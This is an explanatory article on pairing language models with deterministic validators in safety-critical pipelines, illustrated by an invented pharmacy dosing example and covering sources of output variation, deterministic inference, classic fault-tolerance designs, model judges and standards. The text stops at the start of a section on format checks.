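# Deterministic checks beside language models in safety-relevant pipelines

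## What varies in a language model's output, and what does a deterministic check add?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In many systems, another program then acts on that text, for example by filing a hospital order, closing a bank alert or running a command on a server. The model can return different texts when given the same request twice, and any of them can be wrong. Some engineers therefore put ordinary code between the model and the program that acts on its output. This code tests the output against written rules or computes its own answer for comparison, and it blocks the output unless the check passes.

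Code of this sort is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever the input, code, rules and reference data are the same. Deterministic code can still be wrong, as a calculator that adds one to every sum would be.

The terms for these pairings are not settled, and "deterministic shadow" has no agreed definition. Here it means deterministic code that receives the same input as the model in the same stage and computes all or part of its own answer to compare with the model's.

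### An invented pharmacy stage

In this invented example, a hospital pharmacy receives prescriptions as free text and needs them as structured orders, with fields for the drug, the dose in milligrams and the number of doses a day. One prescription, for a child who weighs 20 kg, reads "250 mg three times a day". The drug's limit is 40 mg per kilogram per day, so the child's daily maximum is 20 × 40 = 800 mg.

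A language model turns the text into an order, which is one stage of the pharmacy's pipeline. A stage has a defined input (the prescription and the child's record), a defined output (the structured order) and a point at which the output takes effect (when the order enters the dispensing queue). Before the queue there is a gate, the point where a check's verdict determines whether an output may take effect. The pharmacy has written a validator, meaning deterministic code that accepts or rejects a model's output by testing stated properties of it. It multiplies the dose by the number of doses and compares the product with 800 mg. If no model output passes, the fallback is for a pharmacist to type the order by hand.

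Suppose the model processes the same prescription three times.

| Order the model returned | Daily total | Right? | Limit rule | Comparison with the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mg, three times | 750 mg | Yes | Accepts | Match |
| 250 mg, four times | 1,000 mg | No | Rejects | Frequency differs |
| 200 mg, three times | 600 mg | No | Accepts | Dose differs |

The third run is a false acceptance, a wrong output that the check lets through. The validator works as written. It tests whether the daily total stays under the limit, and 600 mg does. Nobody wrote a test for whether the order matches what the doctor wrote. The child would get a fifth less of the drug than the doctor prescribed.

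The last column shows what a shadow would add. A short parser looks in the prescription for a number followed by "mg" and for a phrase of frequency, finds 250 and three, and compares them with the model's fields. It works without information about the drug or its limit, but would fail on phrasings such as "a quarter of a gram with meals". "Check" here means either a validator or a deterministic shadow. A deterministic shadow is different from release shadowing, where a team runs a new model version on copied traffic before launch without using its answers.

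### Sampling, rounding and server load

Why would one prescription give three orders at all? Part of the answer is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature:

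P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose "three" has a logit of 5, "four" has a logit of 3 and every other token has a negligible probability. At temperature 1, the odds are e² to one in favor of "three", so the software draws "four" about 12% of the time. At 0.7, it draws "four" about 5% of the time. At temperature zero, it always picks "three", the token with the highest logit, instead of drawing at random.

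Even then, the output often varies, because the logits themselves change between runs. Computers store most fractional numbers in a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Models compute their logits using very long sums of this kind.

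The order of those sums depends on who else is using the server. To keep its graphics processors (GPUs) busy, a server groups waiting requests into batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the way each sum is split and recombined by the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, depends on the size of the batch. The sums for a request processed alone are therefore rounded differently from those for the same request in a large batch. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that this is the main cause of variation in hosted models, since batch size varies with load. The effect also occurs on other types of processor. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes their post on his blog, contrasts it with an older explanation that attributed the variation to the order in which processor cores finish.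 According to the post, a typical pass through a model contains hardly any operations that depend on that order.

Differences this small rarely change a word, but when one does, the rest of the text can change too, because each new token depends on those before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first one at a time and then in batches under a load of six requests a second, with each output fixed at 512 tokens. Usually the two outputs for a request matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first mismatch, the next run of matching tokens was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

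Rounding differences have little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Shorter answers also varied less because they contain fewer tokens that could change. A structured order is short, and a model reading "three times a day" in clear type should put nearly all the probability on one answer. Orders should change between runs more often when the prescription is ambiguous or smudged.

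Callers cannot always turn sampling off, either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports the same restriction for some reasoning models. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patient identifiers from clinical notes, found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept a temperature setting on Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offered no way to set a random seed. The study ran its three best configurations five times each on identical inputs, and the results varied, including those from models run at a temperature of zero.

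### How far repeated runs differ

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest measured parallel to the pharmacy. The researchers took 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which a model reads patient records and places orders. They ran each task five times with every input held fixed, using two small open models at two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compared the resulting orders, ignoring timestamps and workflow status when comparing clinical content. Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the set of orders differed across the five runs. In 26 tasks, the model ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. In 28, the runs that placed orders differed in the coded value, dose or substance to test for.

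At a temperature of 0.05, the same model's orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but only in things like where the order went, never in clinical content. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed no difference in clinical content at either setting. Both models are weak, passing between 18% and 31% of runs, and according to the study, none of its rates generalise. The study does establish that the divergence exists and that a score can hide it. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark gave the same failing verdict to materially different behaviour.

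Average results from larger hosted models appear to vary much less. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) drew three samples at temperature 1 from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each of 730 cases about drug resistance, with the cases in two versions, for a total of 8,760 judgments. The overall rate at which a model endorsed a drug changed by at most 4.8 percentage points between samples. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times over 43 software requirements. Its success rate stayed near 96% each time, but only 33 of the 43 requirements got the same number of valid test cases in every run, and even those test cases could differ. With newer models, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) repeated a set of clinical questions three times under one configuration. GPT-5.4's score for verbatim quotation stayed between 98.2 and 98.4,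 while its score on another measure, abbreviated CCR, ranged from 75.6 to 81.3. Claude Sonnet 5's CCR score ranged from 36.4 to 40.6.

A stable average is somewhat reassuring when choosing a model. It is less useful at a gate that must pass or block a single child's order, because errors can shift from one case to another while the total stays the same.

Unanimity, the share of cases in which every run reaches the same decision, depends on how many times each case is run. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of models that used tools to investigate synthetic bank alerts and data problems. On the alerts, with three runs per case, Claude Sonnet 4 was unanimous in 82% of cases, Claude Opus 4 in 72% and Gemini Flash in 68%. If a model returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ +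 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Unanimity was therefore harder to reach for a local model that Khatchadourian ran eight times per case than for a hosted one he ran three times.

Measured consistency also depends on what is compared. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a trade record with a negative price, all three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in the decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. Comparing only the decisions would miss that difference. Comparing raw text, on the other hand, overstates the variation. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models almost never repeated an answer word for word, with self-agreement between 0.11 and 0.26, while a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. The amount of rewording also depends on the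 model. In Lee's *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), which used temperature zero throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 27.5% distinct texts in 120 generations, while GPT-4.1 kept changing its wording without much change in meaning. The pharmacy can avoid most of this problem because it compares one dose with another, without having to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same thing.

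Some setups do repeat exactly. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a 480-run study of financial tasks, found that two models of seven to eight billion parameters gave identical output in all 16 runs of each condition at temperature zero. Five models are weak evidence for the paper's inference that smaller models are more deterministic. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that output at temperature zero was exactly reproducible on their own machines, so they used 0.05 to have variation to measure.

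### Rewording the request, and replacing the model

All of those experiments held the input fixed, but in a working pipeline the input can change too. The model in the pharmacy receives the prescription together with instructions, the child's record and perhaps pages fetched by a search. A change in any of these changes the input, even if the prescription is identical. If the child's weight changed between two runs, for example, a different order may be correct. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which tools may return fresh data, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen responses.

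A model's output can vary with the wording of a prompt as well as between runs of the same prompt, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both on the same models. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt was repeated exactly, and in 57% when the input was changed slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from about 9% to 27%. *From Mutation to Medication* tested its drug cases in two further templates and found the same direction of effect and the same ranking of models, but different magnitudes. A perfectly repeatable model could still give one order for "250 mg three times a day" and another for "250 mg, 3x daily", and repeating the first phrase would never reveal the difference.

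The model itself can also change. A company calls a hosted model by name, and the provider can change the model behind that name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. DeepSeek's identifier deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases. Anthropic and Google both document aliases that move to newer versions. All nine providers offer some dated or versioned identifier, but only five document one that a customer can pin to a fixed snapshot. Providers can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the routing around a model without changing its weights. Abraham and Bucknall note that setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within a snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service.

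Documentation shows only the changes that providers announce, so Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced ones. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a given model) and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These probabilities fluctuate between requests because of load and rounding, so they flagged a change only when the average shifted far outside an endpoint's usual range. Users expect an endpoint to serve the same model every day, but the study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models whose weights are public, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

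In an older paper from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou examined ChatGPT's behaviour over time. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the paper compared versions openly identified as different, so it is evidence that successive releases behave differently, not that a provider altered a fixed version.

None of this touches the validator. Its verdict on "250 mg, four times" is the same whichever model version produced the order.

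### Making the model itself repeatable

To remove any variation that batching causes, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add up every sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's summary of that work, reports second-hand that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 distinct outputs without the kernels and matched completely with them. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, now offer modes based on this approach.

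Making a model's output deterministic slows inference. Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication at 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. In SGLang, a single request for deterministic output slows the whole batch. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second, but when one of them needed deterministic output, the total dropped to about 415.

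The paper's own system, LLM-42, lets the fast, slightly unstable computation run and repairs the result afterwards. It relies on the kernels adding numbers in the same order for every input of the same shape. The steps for a window of four tokens are as follows.

1. The server processes the prompt in a way that avoids arbitrary batching, which yields a first token that is the same in every run.
2. It generates three more candidate tokens at full speed, in whatever batch happens to be running.
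3. It feeds the four tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size, so that the sums always run in the same order. This pass gives its own version of the three candidates plus one further token.
4. If the candidates match, the server releases them together with the extra token. If they diverge, it keeps the matching ones, takes the replacement token from the fixed pass, discards the rest and resumes from there.
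5. In both cases it overwrites the stored intermediate results with those from the fixed pass, so that old rounding differences cannot leak into later tokens.

When one request in eleven had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of the unrestricted speed. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 recomputed about 11% of the tokens in the heaviest workload, and in one of the tested settings it was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The paper reports tests on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It calls the fixed pass a "verifier", which could be misleading here because the pass compares the model with itself and doesn't check whether the tokens are true.

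A production setting called "deterministic" can hold for one model and fail for another. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position both reach. The tests varied the batch, the way the server splits a long prompt, and its reuse of stored results from earlier requests. They also compared logits computed while generating a text with logits from feeding the finished text back in. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the deterministic modes passed every comparison, though one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 cases on that last test. For Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed somewhere in every category. A mismatch in the logits need not change a word of the output, and *Vosti* notes that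 it need not be a bug.

Vosti, the researchers' own inference engine, runs on a single GPU. It fixes the choice of kernels in advance and reuses a stored result only when the whole preceding text is identical. A machine-assisted proof shows that neither scheduling nor storage can alter a request's logits, given stated assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated workload of long sessions it was slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang and slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

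Both systems also need control of the server. A pharmacy that rents its model through a provider's interface cannot install either one.

### A repeatable error is still an error

Suppose the pharmacy did run its model on such an engine, and the model had to read a smudged prescription for 250 mg. It gives "200" a probability of 0.55 and "250" a probability of 0.45 (these numbers are also invented). With sampling at temperature 1, the order is right about 45% of the time. With deterministic inference at temperature zero, the order is for 200 mg on every run, which is always wrong. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be right on every run. Repeatability therefore has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

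Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that always returns logits of zero and the same token, which fully meets their definition. Less extreme cases occur in practice. In Khatchadourian's data, the model Granite 3.3 scored 100% for repeating its decisions and 100% for repeating its tool use over 400 runs. It never called a tool, so the tool-use score reflects only identical empty lists. The decision score is hardly more reliable, because the test program filled in "investigate" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output, and the logs do not separate those cases from real answers.

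Another use of repeatability has the same limit. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a method in which other machines regenerate random pieces of an output to check whether the claimed model produced it. Replaying the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.59 seconds, against 32.13 seconds for the whole answer. The method needs identical hardware and software throughout, and a match confirms only where the text came from. The paper calls the replaying machines "validators", but they do not check whether, for example, a dose is within its limit.

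Deterministic inference still lets an engineer reproduce the bad order on demand and an auditor rerun last month's decision, as long as the same model and deployment still exist. But it only reduces how much the outputs vary, and the child's safety depends on which output reaches the queue.

A deterministic check limits which outputs can take effect. Its specification is the set of written rules and limits it enforces, and it is sound if everything it accepts satisfies that specification. If the pharmacy's validator is sound and there is no bypass (a route by which a model's output can take effect without passing the gate), then every order in the queue totals at most 40 mg per recorded kilogram per day. This holds at any temperature and server load, even if the model gives different outputs for the same input. A model that varies more will send more orders to the pharmacist, perhaps many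 more, but every order in the queue will still be within the limit.

The validator guarantees only what its specification covers, which is how the 200 mg order got through. It also depends on accurate reference data. If the child's weight is wrongly recorded as 18 kg, the limit is 720 mg and the validator rejects the correct 750 mg order. If the weight is recorded as 30 kg, the limit is 1,200 mg and the validator wrongly accepts 250 mg four times a day on every run.

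## Why do some designs require a deterministic check in the same stage?

The pharmacy needs a validator because testing cannot establish in advance that its model never writes a dangerous order. Suppose the team runs the model on 3,000 old prescriptions and finds no order above the limit. If the true rate of such orders were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this clean result would still be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that handles 2,000 prescriptions a day could therefore pass the test and still face about two such orders a day.

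The calculation also assumes that future prescriptions resemble the old ones. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of robots and other systems that rely on language models, Samani and Atkeson (2026) note that tests before deployment estimate reliability only for inputs like those in the tests. The pharmacy's evidence of reliability would therefore weaken as soon as it received prescriptions from a new clinic with its own abbreviations.

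Nobody can test the validator on every input either, but it consists of one multiplication and one comparison, so an engineer can prove that it never accepts a daily total above the limit on record. Such proofs do not scale to models with billions of weights. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend focusing formal proof on the parts of a system whose correctness engineers can specify. They add that a strong benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system stays within its limits.

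A clean test also provides evidence about only one version of the model. The pharmacy would have to repeat the 3,000 runs whenever its provider replaced the model, and it would not know to do so if the provider didn't announce the change.

A deterministic check is practical because some properties take much less computation to check than to produce. Graph colouring, a standard problem in computer science, means giving each point of a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. With 15 points and three colours, there are 3¹⁵ possible colourings, or about 14 million. Checking a proposed colouring takes one pass over the links, and a 15-point network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines has at most 39 links.

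Checking the dose limit is also simpler than the model's task, because the model has to interpret free text while the validator only multiplies two numbers. Other properties are harder to check. To check whether an order matches what the doctor wrote, code has to read the prescription too, which is most of the model's task. The pharmacy's short parser avoids this difficulty only for prescriptions in a common form.

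The check must also run early enough. If the pharmacy applied its limit rule in a nightly audit, the same code would produce the same verdicts, but a child might already have taken the medicine. Later stages may also lack information the check needs. Software that fills bottles might receive an order for 1,000 mg a day without the child's weight, so it could not calculate the limit. An audit may be enough for an output that is easy to undo, such as a draft label, and it adds no delay.

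The timing of a check matters even more when a model takes many actions in a row. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks in ordinary language and tested every action against a hidden set of formal rules. When models wrote a complete plan before acting, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted one step at a time and an impossible action ended the attempt, no configuration exceeded 40%. Most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. A check on the finished sequence would have identified that action, but only after the model had taken it.

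### Recovery blocks, the safety bag and Simplex

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software decades before language models. In 1975 Brian Randell, a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, described recovery blocks in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*. Large programs contained design errors that testing had missed, so he proposed writing important parts in more than one version and testing the results while the program ran.

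1. The program saves the values it may need to restore.
2. It runs the primary version of the routine.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program continues.
4. If the result fails, the program restores the saved values, runs an alternate version and tests that result in the same way.
5. If no version passes, the block signals an error to the surrounding program.

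The acceptance test does not have to prove that a result is correct. For a routine that sorts numbers, it might check that the output is in ascending order and has the same total as the input. A faulty routine that turned 5 and 3 into 4 and 4 would pass. The pharmacy's limit rule is an acceptance test that can also pass a wrong result, and the pharmacist is the last alternate. The pharmacy has little to restore after a rejection because the order has not yet entered the queue.

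In a recovery block, the test and the routine may run on the same computer and come from the same team. A "safety bag" separates them. The first edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, describes it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. The monitor watches the main computer and keeps the system out of unsafe states. It checks only whether actions are safe, not whether they are correct. Elektra, an Austrian system for controlling railway points and signals, used this design from the late 1980s. One channel worked out the commands, which then had to pass a separately written set of safety rules.

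A railway has a fairly simple safe state, in which the trains are stopped, but the pharmacy has no equivalent because withholding a drug can also harm the child. When the gate blocks a bad order, a pharmacist therefore needs to follow up so that the child still gets appropriate treatment.

The Simplex architecture adds a second controller that is ready to take over. Danbing Seto and colleagues described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while a system is running, and Lui Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks and describe its three parts. A complex controller performs well but has no safety guarantee. A simple, trusted controller can stop the system or keep it stable. A monitor decides which of the two controls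 the system.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. A rover moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until an obstacle is 1 metre away, the rover will hit it even if the controller brakes perfectly. The monitor must switch at 2 metres plus the distance the rover covers before the brakes respond. For a balancing machine, engineers calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is sure to regain balance, and the monitor switches before the machine leaves that set.

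Nesti and colleagues built such systems for a balancing pendulum and a rover. They ran the neural network under Linux and put the monitor and the simple controller in a separate protected environment on the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side would not disable the safeguard. The monitor can also switch to the simple controller when the network's answer arrives too late. However, alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and engineers have to work out a new switching rule for each system.

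That rule depends on knowing how the machine will move, and the pharmacy has no equivalent. A prescription does not move gradually towards an overdose, so a check cannot detect one approaching. The pharmacy can still use Simplex's division of labour, in which the complex part does most of the work and a simpler part determines when the complex part may not act.

### Would a second language model do as well?

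None of this shows that the check must be ordinary code. A second language model could compare the order with the prescription, and it might correctly interpret "a quarter of a gram with meals", which the parser can't read. The pharmacy also wouldn't have to write rules.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested this idea with GPT-4, then a leading model, in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). They used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the blocks end in the required arrangement. VAL, a deterministic validator, checks this by simulating the plan step by step.

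The researchers generated 100 random problems and tested three arrangements. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a single plan for each problem. In the other two, it could revise a rejected plan for up to 15 rounds. One of these used VAL to check the plans and report what was wrong, and the other used GPT-4 itself with a separate prompt. VAL made the final check in all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Valid final plans | Average rounds |
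|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, revising with GPT-4 as judge | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4, revising with VAL | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

The judge was lenient, accepting 54 of the 55 valid final plans in its own arrangement and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Samani and Atkeson calculate that, as a final check on these 100 plans, it would stop seven invalid plans and wrongly reject one valid plan. If this judge had controlled a gate, 92 plans would have passed, 41% of them invalid. With VAL at the gate, 88 plans would have passed, all valid under the rules of Blocksworld, and the other 12 problems would have gone to the fallback.

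The figure of 38 out of 45 overstates how often GPT-4 would accept a randomly chosen invalid plan. The loop stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan. When the judge correctly rejected an invalid plan, GPT-4 usually replaced it with a new one, and the rejected plan wasn't counted. The final plans were therefore disproportionately ones the judge was likely to accept.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a later paper from the same group, tested the judge outside the loop. It reports that GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 18.6%, and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. These counts may be unreliable, because they add up to 88 errors while the accuracy reported beside them implies 141. If the 18.6% rate is right and a model in a loop submits five invalid plans, each with an independent chance of acceptance,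 the probability that the judge will accept at least one is 1 − 0.814⁵, or about 64%. A sound validator rejects every invalid plan, however many the model submits.

GPT-4 made the opposite error on other problems. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, and the share of problems solved fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2% with self-critique. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the share fell from 5% to 3%. A sound checker raised both shares to between 34% and 38%, depending on the puzzle and the feedback.

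It is less clear how much of the improvement came from VAL's explanations. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 74% of 50 problems when VAL reported only that a plan was invalid, and 86% when VAL named the first error. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the detail made little difference, but the gap was substantial in the larger follow-up, where the corresponding Blocksworld figures were 60% and 87%. With no feedback and up to 25 attempts at the same question, GPT-4 produced a plan that VAL accepted for 72% of problems. Much of the gain therefore came from repeated guessing, which is useful only with a checker that can identify valid plans. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that feedback from VAL led GPT-4 to valid plans for 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had first failed.

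Stechly and colleagues argue that checking a plan is not necessarily easier for a language model than producing one, because the model generates its verdict the same way it generates a plan. People who are optimistic about model judges reason that checking is often easier than producing, but the paper attributes that advantage to algorithms that actually carry out the check.

### What newer models change

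The planning results for GPT-4 are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 with 30 minutes and one processor core per task. GPT-3.5, released before GPT-4, solved none. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. They checked every plan with the plan validator VAL and discarded those that failed, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid.

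Models have also become better at judging plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) repeated the Blocksworld experiment with models from October 2024. On problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's first plans were valid 49.8% of the time. This rose to 89.3% when the model judged its own plans by majority vote over five verdicts, and to 91.5% when it received feedback from a validator instead. The gap was wider on problems with up to seven blocks, at 79.5% for self-critique with a single verdict and 92.7% for the validator. False acceptances were still the most common error.

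The prompt explains much of the improvement. It contained the formal rules and instructions to take each action in turn, test its preconditions and write out the resulting state, which is roughly the procedure that VAL follows. In a separate test on the larger problems, the full prompt raised the score from 56.1% on the first attempts to 79.5%, while a general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5%. So the judge did best when it followed a validator's procedure, and its reliability depended on a few lines of instruction.

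*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a J.P. Morgan study, reports the highest score for a model judge. Given simplified planning problems, GPT-5 classified plans as valid or invalid with 99.59% accuracy, compared with 80.37% for GPT-4o. About 0.35% of the plans GPT-5 accepted were invalid. If that rate held in use, 10,000 accepted plans would include about 35 invalid ones.

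The same study tested a deterministic tool, with a worse result. GPT-5 translated each plan into a formal description, and a program called a model checker tested whether the plan, as described, reached the goal. Accuracy was 95.89%, even after the researchers excluded the 6.87% of cases that produced no verdict. The model checker applies its logic the same way every time, but some of GPT-5's descriptions passed without fully reflecting the plan. VAL avoids this problem in Blocksworld because people wrote the rules in advance and the plan needs almost no translation. A pharmacy would lose this advantage if its language model supplied the child's weight to the validator.

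Results are weaker on everyday tasks. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested how well several models found mistakes in people's plans for household tasks. Nearly all the errors DeepSeek-R1 flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the errors in the plans. Gemini 2.5 did best overall. In the step-by-step experiments of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an agent with a critic did no better than a simpler one without it.

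A good current model can therefore perform nearly as well as a validator on small problems with explicit rules, but those are also the problems for which a validator is easiest to write. The judge's 99.59% is a test result with the same limits as the pharmacy's 3,000 clean runs, and a new version of the judge would need a new test. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the first model.

A second model is easier to justify where nobody can write the rules. Bohnet and colleagues point out that most planning tasks of practical interest, such as arranging a holiday from a loosely worded request, have no perfect evaluator. In the pharmacy, a second model could check prescriptions that the parser cannot read for mismatches and send doubtful ones to the pharmacist. The limit rule would still be the final check on the daily total.

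### What standards and regulators require

Many official texts on this subject call for an independent safeguard, which is not necessarily a deterministic one. A safeguard is more independent the less likely it is to be wrong for the same reason as the model. A second model from another company might be fairly independent, but it would not be deterministic. A deterministic validator would not be independent if its limits came from the same faulty table as the model's instructions.

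Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. This legal category includes safety components of some regulated products. The article lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one possible way to achieve robustness. A provider could use a deterministic check to help show compliance, but the article does not require one, or even an independent safeguard. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply.

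IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how much risk reduction they must provide, and it recommends techniques for each level. The list of software techniques in the 2010 edition includes diverse monitors, which are successors to the safety bag. The standard recommends that these monitors be independent of the main program, whether they run on the same computer or a separate one. The same list marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level except the lowest.

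ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, provides information for engineers but imposes no requirements. Its scope includes AI-controlled equipment that a separate, non-AI function keeps safe. The pharmacy's design is close to this arrangement, although the report presents it as one option among several.

In December 2025, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies in Australia and elsewhere published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is also advisory. It is for organisations whose computers run physical equipment such as pumps and power grids. It recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. It does not specify whether a person, a relay or a program should make those decisions instead.

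Much of the relevant material in aviation and nuclear power is still draft or advisory. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) review it in *GURU*, a paper describing their company's system, in which a rules engine checks the proposals of learned models. They write in the abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" this pattern, but the documents they list support a weaker claim. These include a 2024 gap assessment by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a proposed rule for very small reactors, a presidential policy memorandum, concept papers and roadmaps from aviation regulators, and an industry standard still in development. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that these do not form a single certification regime.

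The aviation documents describe putting a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits on its behaviour and a person supervising. They call for an independent safeguard, but the nuclear gap assessment comes closer to specifying what kind, because it favours physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration first used AI for airspace management in a system it introduced in September 2026, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart under that system.

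Grosvenor and colleagues go further than the documents they review. They think language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, though the models can help people state what they want and review the evidence.

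## What kinds of deterministic check are used, and how well do they work?

The pharmacy's limit rule is one of several kinds of deterministic check. Some test only whether an output is well formed, while others calculate what an action would do to a physical system. Checking a stronger property usually requires more information, and someone has to write more of it down in advance.

### Format checks and constrained decoding

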